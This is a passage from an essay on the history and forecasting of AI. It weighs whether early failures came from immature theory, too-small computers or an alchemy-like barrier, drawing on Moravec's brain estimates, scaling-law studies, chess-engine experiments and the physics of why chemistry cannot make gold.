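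Yudkowsky used the fallacy to explain why people misjudge other minds, but it also applies to both sides of the early dispute over AI. A researcher who feels that a program is on the verge of thinking may be describing only his own impression. A critic who concludes that no machine could have intelligence because he finds it baffling makes the same error. Papert had already accused Dreyfus of something similar. Yudkowsky raised a related objection to people who said nobody could ever build an AI with reliably good motives. A claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it.

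The failures are still informative despite the fallacy, because how long people stay ignorant of something depends partly on how hard it is to understand. Capable researchers worked on translation and common sense for decades without gaining the understanding they expected. This is some evidence that the understanding is hard to get, but much weaker evidence that nobody can get it.

### Misleading names and mistaken intuitions

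Thirty years before Yudkowsky's draft, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described how the illusion of understanding arises in the laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability and therefore "on the border of crackpottery". One practice he criticized was the use of the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, but the computer would run it the same way under any other name. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone, including himself, that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

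McDermott attacked two other mistakes and admitted to making all three himself, according to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine. One was to believe that a program's parts would work together if only they could communicate in English. The other was to list the faults of a program's first version and then act as if a second version without them already existed. This discouraged other people from doing the work. It could also produce a series of promising first versions with no successors, much the same pattern that Dreyfus had taken as a sign of a barrier.

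In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took up McDermott's argument. She blamed the field's repeated overconfidence on four fallacies, one of which was the use of wishful names. She found such names on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. When programs outscored people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension", journalists reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But on many such tests, programs could find the right answers through statistical shortcuts, without having the skill the test was named for.

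Another fallacy is to regard every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell traced this criticism to Dreyfus, who compared such progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon. People had called the chess computer Deep Blue a first step, and later said the same of IBM's question-answering system Watson and then of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3.

People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Recognising a face or walking through a crowd takes no conscious effort, yet programmers found these abilities harder to reproduce than chess. Mitchell adopted the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. Herbert Simon made the mistake of equating ease with simplicity when he said that everything of interest in cognition takes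 longer than the tenth of a second a person needs to recognise their mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher on neural networks, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, then or in the near future.

The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine with enough computing power and the right software would not need a body. Mitchell cited psychological and linguistic research suggesting that even abstract concepts grow out of bodily experience. She thought the main thing machines lacked was common sense, by which she meant the knowledge of space, time, causes and other agents that infants seem to have, together with the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies.

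GPT-3 now looks like a poor example of a false first step, because later models of the same kind translate, write software and answer questions on most subjects. These models have no bodies, so those tasks do not require one, though others may. Mitchell's points about names and intuition hold up better, but they do not show that AI is always harder than people think. Someone who cannot judge a task's difficulty by how it feels may overestimate it as well as underestimate it, so her premises support uncertainty in both directions.

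### McCarthy's missing ideas

John McCarthy, who had defended AI against Lighthill, accepted this uncertainty. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) answered "Sure" to the question of whether people would ever build human-level AI. To the question of when, he answered "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He did not think it would be enough to make computers another thousand times faster, build bigger neural networks, or add more hand-written facts to Cyc, a large database of common sense. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, added that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

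McCarthy thought the most important missing piece was a theory of common-sense reasoning, and he hoped to write it in the language of mathematical logic. One obstacle was that in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, as it often does in everyday reasoning. For example, a person who hears about a bird assumes that it can fly, and drops the assumption on learning that it is a penguin. From the 1970s onwards, McCarthy and others developed logics in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions.

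A harder problem was that nobody can set a limit in advance on which facts might matter. McCarthy illustrated this with an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a line and measure the line, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Dreyfus had raised the same difficulty with his example of a racehorse that might be allergic to goldenrod, and concluded that digital computers could not overcome it, while McCarthy considered it an unsolved scientific problem and listed ways to work on it.

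He also argued that if people still do a task better than computers, or if computers need a great deal of computation to match them, then the programmers "lack understanding of the intellectual mechanisms" the task requires. By this test, researchers still did not understand chess after Deep Blue's victory, because the machine had done many millions of times as much computation as a human player. A success that depends on heavy computation therefore reveals an immature theory just as a failure does. This makes the test a reasonable measure of scientific understanding but a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

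### Networks that succeeded without the theory

Yudkowsky's own example of wishful thinking provides a good test of the view. He wrote that some early researchers had believed that a layered neural network trained by backpropagation would be "intelligent", and he thought their hopes had more in common with alchemy than with civil engineering. Backpropagation is a method for calculating how much each connection in a network contributes to its errors. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error, and changes every connection strength slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, the rule is

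θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the connection strengths, L(θ) for the error they produce, ∇L(θ) for how the error changes with each strength, and η for the size of the step. The rule contains nothing about grammar, chess or the nature of intelligence.

Today's language models are layered networks whose makers train them with refinements of this rule. Their design, size and training data are very different from those of the early networks, but nobody had to find a theory of intelligence before building them. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that neural networks perform many tasks at a superhuman level, while science has no unified account of why or how. (Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.)

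This outcome is consistent with one part of the immature-theory view, that the early failures were weak evidence about whether the goal was attainable. It contradicts the stronger claim that success had to wait until researchers understood intelligence. It also casts doubt on the idea that a missing theory was the whole reason for the failures, because progress came while the theory was still missing.

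The diagnosis fits symbolic AI much better than the field as a whole. Symbolic AI required programmers to write down the rules of common sense, which they could not do without knowing them. People who train a neural network don't have to state the rules, because the network learns regularities from examples. So at least some of what McCarthy and Yudkowsky attributed to an immature science was due to the limits of symbolic methods.

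Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he warned of danger and never said that people had to understand AI to build it. His chapter supports them. He pointed out that natural selection produced humans by keeping chance mutations that worked. He then described a path to catastrophe in which AI arrives through a "similar accretion of working algorithms". Its makers do not deeply understand the combined system but wrongly believe it will be friendly. He also acknowledged that neural networks had become more powerful over decades, but objected that their users could not tell how they reached decisions.

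The reply is correct about the chapter, but Yudkowsky still misjudged which research would succeed. In blog posts of the same period, he mocked the hope that intelligence would emerge from a network just because it was complicated and interconnected like a brain. "And nothing happens", he wrote. "Why should it?" This was a fair comment on the networks of the time. Mitchell recalls that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on relatively simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. But the people he mocked had picked the more productive line of research, even if some did so for a poor reason.

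McCarthy was wrong to expect so little from bigger networks, though the networks that succeeded also had new designs and training methods. He had already conceded in his 2004 slides that a system that learns or evolves might reach human-level intelligence without anyone gaining the understanding that success through logic would bring.

A defender of the view can also point to the amount of computation that training takes. A training procedure, rather than a person, found the connection strengths in a language model, making an enormous number of small corrections and using far more text than any person reads. By McCarthy's test, it took this much computation because people don't understand the task. This reading is plausible, but it makes theory a way to save computation, whereas the original claim was that nobody could succeed without a theory.

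### How much theory exists now

The defence of this view that has held up best is that people are still much better at building AI systems than at predicting what they will do. Jamie Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, yet they describe current understanding as "primitive". Researchers discovered most training methods by trial and error, and theory has little influence on daily practice. For simple models, older mathematics can guarantee how well a system trained on a sample will do on new cases, but large networks do better than it can guarantee or explain. Simon and colleagues add that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than they were ten or twenty years ago.

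The difficulty comes from the networks' complexity, not from anything hidden. A vast number of quantities affect one another at once, and the training data have no simple description. Dreyfus could say in 1965 that nobody knew the equations governing the brain, but the equations governing a neural network are known exactly, and its makers can record every connection strength at every step of training.

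Jamie Simon and colleagues nevertheless see a theory emerging from five lines of work:

- Theorists have solved the equations of learning exactly for some simplified networks, such as those in which each layer only adds and rescales its inputs.
- They have found that networks become easier to analyse in the limit where the layers are infinitely wide or infinitely many.
- Experiments have turned up simple numerical laws, including some that relate a network's performance to its size and data.
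- Researchers have learned to separate out the effects of some of the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size η.
- Different networks trained on different tasks often behave in similar ways, which suggests that a common explanation exists.

Some of this work is already useful. Engineers can adjust certain settings on a small, cheap network and reuse them on a large one. The paper compares the hoped-for theory to the branches of physics that describe a material as a whole without following every particle. Such a theory should predict the overall results of training, though it would not explain each of a network's answers.

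The paper also notes that technology has often come before the science that explains it. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had the theory of thermodynamics, and early aircraft designers relied heavily on trial and error. In both cases the machines helped motivate the theory, and in aviation the theory then led to better machines. These precedents count against the idea that immature theory must prevent success. They are also the main reason to expect that understanding will catch up, although two favourable cases cannot show how long that will take.

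### Whether anyone can predict new abilities

With a useful theory for forecasting AI, developers could predict what a larger model will be able to do before they train it. They can already forecast fairly well how accurately a language model will predict the next piece of text as they increase its size and training. Forecasting its performance on a particular task is much harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple trends in controlled experiments, but that in realistic conditions, sudden new abilities, noisy measurements and differences in training frequently break those trends. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes 28 tasks with irregular results. Larger models did worse on some, and on others they improved abruptly or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026)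 still calls reliable prediction of task performance "a challenge".

Abrupt improvement is a problem for forecasters because small models may all score close to zero, which gives them no trend to extend. In November 2026 a Stanford group published a partial solution. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made test problems easier by giving models help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution. Small models that failed the original problems could then solve some of them, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form, the law they fitted is

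accuracy = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(aC + bH + c)</sup>)

where C is the logarithm of the computing used in training, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the small models. Because C and H enter as a sum, a certain amount of help has the same effect as a certain increase in computing. The researchers measured small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of a large model to forecast how it would do unaided. The law they used in practice had extra terms, which allow accuracy to stay flat before it starts to rise and to level off below 100 percent.

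The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model in one family, trained with 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, solved 25.9 percent of them. A hinted law fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law's prediction from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's computing reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and two harder tests, covering competition mathematics and expert-level questions, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

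This is progress in predicting abilities that small models do not yet show, and it weakens the claim that new abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the law is a curve that fits the measurements well, and nobody has derived it from an account of how networks learn. It also forecasts a score on a test chosen in advance. The hints came from worked solutions, and the most accurate GSM8K forecast relied on a stronger model that was given the solution and influenced the small models' choice of words. Researchers therefore cannot use this kind of hint to predict when a machine will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

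## The view that the computers were too small

In his 1968 memo, Papert supposed for the sake of argument that AI's failures showed the tasks were beyond the computers of the time. He wrote that one could still ask whether a computer with "a thousand or a million times ..." would do better. If it would, the barrier was computing capacity, and some of the ideas that had failed may have been sound.

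How much a bigger computer helps depends on the program. With the simplest way of playing chess, even a million times the speed would have made little difference, because at Shannon's rate of 900 times the work for each further move by both players, the faster machine could look only about two moves further ahead. But programmers of the 1960s already knew a better method, now called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it drops that move and ignores the remaining replies. At best this cuts the number of positions to about its square root, so the same gain in speed lets the program look about four moves further ahead instead of two.

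Papert counted programming labor and memory as part of capacity, along with speed. He mentioned ideas that might need a hundred man-years of programming or a billion bits (125 megabytes) of memory. A robot that sees would need knowledge of shadows, perspective and the stability of objects, perhaps more than one programmer could supply with one computer. Yet each experiment Dreyfus cited had taken less programming than a new programming language. Papert also gave print readers as a case where the obstacle had already been overcome. Dreyfus had listed them among AI's disappointments, but Papert thought they were easy to design and hard only to make cheaper per word than human transcribers. Computing was getting cheaper, and by 1968 buyers could choose among several dozen kinds of print reader.

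Papert expected people to put the knowledge into the machines. He dismissed as romantic the hope that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Neural networks, which have since benefited most from extra computing capacity, are closer to those self-organising machines than to machines given their knowledge by people.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to estimate how much capacity a machine would need. As a student of McCarthy's in the early 1970s, he found his laboratory's main computer far too slow for even simple real-time vision, which went against McCarthy's view that only theory was missing.

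Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is well understood, and robot vision programs do a similar job. His calculation has three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. This is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
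3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

In the third step, Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, though nobody had measured this. As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, which was roughly Kasparov's equal at chess. When it played, its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

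Moravec's history of AI hardware is stronger evidence that hardware held AI back. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. As computers got cheaper, laboratories gave more researchers their own machines instead of buying faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved through the decades when much of AI seemed stuck. One would expect this if hardware was the barrier, but it does not prove it, because chess also has exact rules and suits search unusually well, so faster machines might have helped other fields less.

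### How much computing power has grown

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The run produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The estimate is a total number of operations, whereas Moravec's figures are speeds, so the clearest comparison is how long each machine would take to do the same work.

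| Machine | Operations per second | Multiple of the 1960 speed | Time for Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory computer, about 1960 | 10<sup>6</sup> at most | 1 | 16 trillion years |
| Deep Blue, 1997, at chess | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3 million | 5 million years |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 700 trillion | 8 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It counts 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip, which is roughly the peak speed, though real training runs more slowly. The comparison also overstates Deep Blue's general-purpose speed, which was only about 1,000 MIPS, because it includes chips that could only play chess.

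Papert's factor of a million is small compared with these ratios. A 1-MIPS computer running continuously from 1960 to 1990 would have performed about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and Grok 4's training took 500 billion times as many. No laboratory of the 1960s could have trained such a model by today's methods, even with complete instructions. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

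The same figures are evidence against the idea that computing power was the only thing missing. A machine with Moravec's estimated brain speed would need about 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training, while a person learns to talk and reason within a few years. Either his estimate is far too low or today's training methods are much less efficient than the brain's. Moravec expected large computers in the factory to train the robots' programs, but even a computer with a thousand times the power of the robots' own, as he thought possible, would need about 160 years.

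### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin."

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. On a fixed machine, the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works at first and is satisfying. But computation gets cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from using the extra power. Progress levels off until someone succeeds with a simpler method that can use it. Sutton names two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and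 gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Lighthill noticed that the working programs of 1973 depended on human knowledge, and he took this as a sign of AI's weakness. Sutton would agree that they depended on it but would blame the researchers' choice of method. His lesson is that the machines were too small and that hand-coded knowledge would not have made good use of bigger ones, so it combines the limit of means and the limit of method described earlier.

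His evidence has a weakness, however, because he chose four fields after it was known which methods had succeeded in them, and did not count general methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. He also acknowledged that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, including convolution, a technique researchers had to invent, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Even in his account of speech recognition, success came when computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

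Sutton doubts that language models are the lesson's greatest success. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he granted that they use a huge amount of computation but said that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn to imitate what people have written. He expected systems that pursue goals and learn from their own experience to overtake them. He had made a similar point in the 2019 essay, where he wrote "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", not agents that contain what people have discovered. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning as well as on imitating text, which brings the models closer to what he wanted.

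Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and another advocate of scaling, has changed his emphasis. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Running a modern chess program at the speed of an old computer separates the effect of better ideas from the effect of faster machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8. Hippke limited the number of positions the program could search, had it play 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs, and worked out which year's hardware could have searched that many positions. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, on which a player 200 points ahead should score about 75 percent. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's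 level, about 2850, at the speed of a 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

Hippke had estimated the speeds of old processors indirectly. When he used measured speeds in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), the date moved to 1997. Ordinary programs on ordinary computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so better programming gave about the same improvement as ten years of hardware progress. He also published the ratings for each amount of search, and some of these ratings are below.

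| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Each row has a sixteenth as much search as the row above. The first cut removes 97 points, the next 403 and the last 899, so a good program can make up for a slow machine only within limits.

Better ideas would have greatly improved computer chess in 1967, but the hardware was probably still too small to win the world championship, as Simon had predicted a computer would. Moravec estimated that chess programs use about 16,000 instructions for each position, so a 1-MIPS computer could search about 11,000 positions in three minutes. Hippke's figures for an old Pentium processor imply only about 3,600. At those speeds, Stockfish 8 would have a rating of roughly 1800 to 2300. That is much better than MacHack, which beat a player rated 1500 in 1967,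 but hundreds of points below a world champion. Even this estimate is too high for the old machine, because Hippke's 2020 test gave the program a gigabyte of memory, about a thousand times as much as a medium-sized computer had in 1980.

Running Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 1997 computer does not show that anyone could have written it in 1997. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which takes modern machines. Some of its better ideas therefore depended on more computing power. Neural-network programs also lose more strength on slow machines, so the experiments' results may not carry over to the systems that now dominate AI.

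In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the related difficulty that programmers design each program for the computers of its day. Comparing an old and a new program on an old machine measures how much better the new ideas are at the old task, while comparing them on a new machine also measures how much better the new program suits bigger computers. He offered a prize for running both tests.

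Hippke tried the second kind of test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a 1990s program, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, so the match didn't show how much worse it was. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, while good home computers had become only eight times faster. Faster hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the improvement in rating, and better programming for the rest. He had tested only fast games, and he later added that no fixed percentage is a good answer, because the gain from extra computing shrinks as computing grows.

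### Better algorithms and more computing in neural networks

Researchers have tried to make the same division for neural networks. Their usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing used had grown about ten-million-fold. By this estimate, computing accounts for about three-fifths of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Such estimates are very uncertain. For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the computing needed for a fixed score halves every nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months.

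Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find what produced the factor of 22,000. They removed improvements from small networks one at a time and measured how much more computing the networks then needed. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted total of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9.

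They then trained networks of different sizes and found that the gain from replacing an earlier design, the LSTM, with the transformer grew with scale. The LSTM reads text one item at a time. To reach a fairly high error rate, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing, and to reach a lower one, about a twenty-ninth. Extending the trend to a typical large model of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold.

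If this is right, the contributions of ideas and machines can't be fully separated, because the best idea of the period gave little benefit on a small computer. All the tested improvements together gave the factor of 7.9 at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, which is as many as a 1-MIPS machine could have done in the thirty years of Moravec's freeze. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1970 would have seen little reason to prefer it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may miss good methods today for the same reason.

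These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model has, and a small error in the measured trend for LSTMs would greatly change the total. Most other studies assume a gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates yearly gains of roughly four to eight times, makes that assumption because there was too little data to test it.

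Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used released models instead of experiments. They collected 809 from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b log C + t + d + e

Here y is the score, C is the computing used in training, t is the progress that all developers shared by a given period, d is a particular developer's advantage, and e is whatever is left. Each tenfold increase in C raised the left-hand side by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

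The computing behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which by the fitted equation multiplied the odds by about 19. Shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing, which only doubled the odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to computing. Below the frontier, by contrast, the computing that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. The equation gives each improvement the same value at every scale, so if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the gains it attributes to computing may have come from computing and good design together.

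Early AI was also short of data, and recent evidence suggests that this mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published training recipes from different years with public text collections from different years. Better data accounted for more of the improvement than better recipes. The standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2019. By 2025 developers drew on the whole internet and trained other programs to pick out the most useful text. The experiment was fairly small, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. Most earlier studies had counted gains from better data as gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

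### What would count against the view

The obvious objection is that defenders of any program that disappoints can say afterwards that the machine was too small, and can say so again if a larger machine disappoints too. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how Moravec's own estimate of the computing needed to match the brain rose from 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in the 1970s to 10<sup>13</sup> in the 1980s and 10<sup>14</sup> in the 1990s. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the hardware in about ten years. By the 1990s he expected it in a cheap computer by about 2030. He gave a reason for each change, such as better data on the retina, but anyone who had waited for the first figure would have found on reaching it that he had raised his estimate.

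The view can be tested when it is applied to a particular method. A method limited only by its computer should improve on a larger one. If performance stays flat through a thousandfold increase in computing and data, something else is limiting the method. Word-by-word translation, which produces output such as "onion/bow", fails this test. If larger language models did worse on some tasks, and the pattern lasted as the models grew further, that would also count against the view.

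A more direct refutation would be a fluent translation program trained with 10<sup>15</sup> operations and only as much text as a 1970s laboratory could have stored. It would show that the early machines were big enough and that researchers lacked the right idea. The known gains in efficiency are far too small for this. Even a factor of 22,000 is tiny beside the factor of 500 billion between the computation used to train Grok 4 and that available during the freeze. Nobody has shown that a vastly more efficient method is impossible, and by Moravec's figures the brain may be using one.

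The strong claim that computing power is enough by itself already looks wrong. Grok 4's developers trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that it lacked the other companies' improvements in method. Hardware has also passed Moravec's threshold without producing human-level intelligence. A single H100 chip performs about ten times as many operations per second as he thought the brain needed. His *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2050 robots running at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence. If such machines are common by then and still fall well short, lack of speed will no longer explain the gap.

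## Whether the history of chemistry supports the comparison with alchemy

Alchemists searched for centuries for a way to turn lead and other cheap metals into gold. Critics have compared AI research to that search since Dreyfus's 1965 paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The comparison is worth testing because scientists now know why the alchemists failed, so we can identify the kind of barrier they faced and ask whether anyone could have recognised it at the time.

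### How critics of AI have used alchemy

Dreyfus used alchemy as an example of early success that misleads people. Alchemists had learned to distil quicksilver (mercury) from what looked like dirt. It was an ore that already contained mercury, and heating it only separated the metal from the sulphur. To get gold from lead, they would have had to produce a metal that was not there. Nobody can do this by chemical means, but Dreyfus thought the success with quicksilver had kept alchemists trying for several hundred years. He thought AI's first programs were misleading researchers in the same way.

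Dreyfus also used alchemy to answer Feigenbaum and Feldman, who had written that no evidence, argument or proof showed an insurmountable hurdle between the programs of the time and human intelligence. He rewrote their words as a fifteenth-century alchemist's, changing the goal to the philosopher's stone, a substance that was supposed to turn any metal into gold. The passage sounded just as reasonable. Dreyfus was right that the lack of a proof that a goal is impossible does not show that anyone is getting closer to it.

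Yudkowsky used alchemists as an example of people who expect a result without knowing what would cause it. He asked how much gold a recipe was supposed to make from how much lead, and why the same reagents would not turn gold into lead, or lead into water.

In *What alchemy and astrology can teach artificial intelligence researchers* (2019), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that princes had given alchemists money that would have been better spent on developing modern chemistry. He thought that dreams of human-like, independent machines were similarly distracting AI researchers from useful tools that people control. But his examples of useful tools include automated translation and face recognition, both of which Dreyfus had said digital computers could not do.

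### The 2017 dispute over machine learning

In 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper that had proved its worth. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that it relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that people understood very poorly. François Chollet, another Google researcher, quoted in MindBlog (2018), gave the example of researchers adopting pet methods for choosing the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule described earlier, without knowing why one was better than another.

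Dreyfus had in mind an alchemist who never makes gold, while Rahimi had in mind one whose recipes work for reasons he can't explain. Rahimi was therefore worried about AI's reliability and was not arguing that it faced a barrier. According to the news report *Google AI Expert*, he thought AI had become too important to society for people to develop it so carelessly.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples include the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, and radio, which came before information theory. Jamie Simon and colleagues later made a weaker version of this point about steam engines and aircraft. LeCun thought this happens because theorists prefer simple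 phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He wrote that criticizing engineers for lacking a theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz." Watt improved the steam engine decades before Carnot and Helmholtz helped to explain it.

LeCun also gave an example from his own field. No theorem guaranteed that training a neural network in small steps would end in a good result, though in practice it usually did. According to LeCun, the lack of a guarantee led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods they could prove would work. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

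This example is stronger than his list of inventions. He chose the inventions because they had worked, so they show that people can succeed without a theory, but not how often. Alchemists had no correct theory either, and they never made gold. A researcher whose method is failing can't tell from the telescope's success whether to continue. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* largely sides with LeCun and adds that people built good ships for thousands of years before anyone had equations for the flow of water. But it also describes alchemy as a "hyper-science" that promised too much.

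The dispute led to practical proposals. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* describes a paper that Rahimi and his collaborators presented in April 2018, which documented examples of the problem and suggested remedies. One remedy was the ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a program one at a time, a method Gundlach and colleagues later used on small language models. Another was to examine performance in detail, in case an improvement in one area had made the program worse in another. Rahimi's complaint is still largely true, since Jamie Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that theory had little influence on daily practice. Language models have improved enormously in the meantime, as one would expect from LeCun's view.

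### Why no chemical recipe makes gold

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons, with electrons around it. The number of protons determines which element it is. Lead has 82 and gold has 79, so turning lead into gold requires removing three protons from each nucleus. Chemical reactions only rearrange the outer electrons. Acids, salts and flames can change lead's colour or combine it with other elements, but every lead nucleus keeps its 82 protons.

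The energies involved show how far short the alchemists' methods fell. Physicists measure such energies in electronvolts.

| Process | Approximate energy per particle |
|---|---|
| Heat of a furnace at 1,000 °C | 0.1 electronvolts |
| Breaking a chemical bond | A few electronvolts |
| Removing one proton from a lead nucleus | 8 million electronvolts |

A furnace can break chemical bonds, even though they need more than the typical energy, because heat is unevenly shared and a few particles always have much more than the rest. The chance that a particle has some large energy E is roughly

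e<sup>−E/kT</sup>

where T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. At 1,000 °C, kT is about 0.11 electronvolts. For a bond that takes 3 electronvolts to break, the chance is about one in a trillion. Atoms in a hot solid vibrate about ten trillion times a second, so each bond gets enough energy several times a second. For a proton that takes 8 million electronvolts to remove, the chance is about one in 10<sup>32,000,000</sup>. No number of furnaces or centuries could make up for odds like that.

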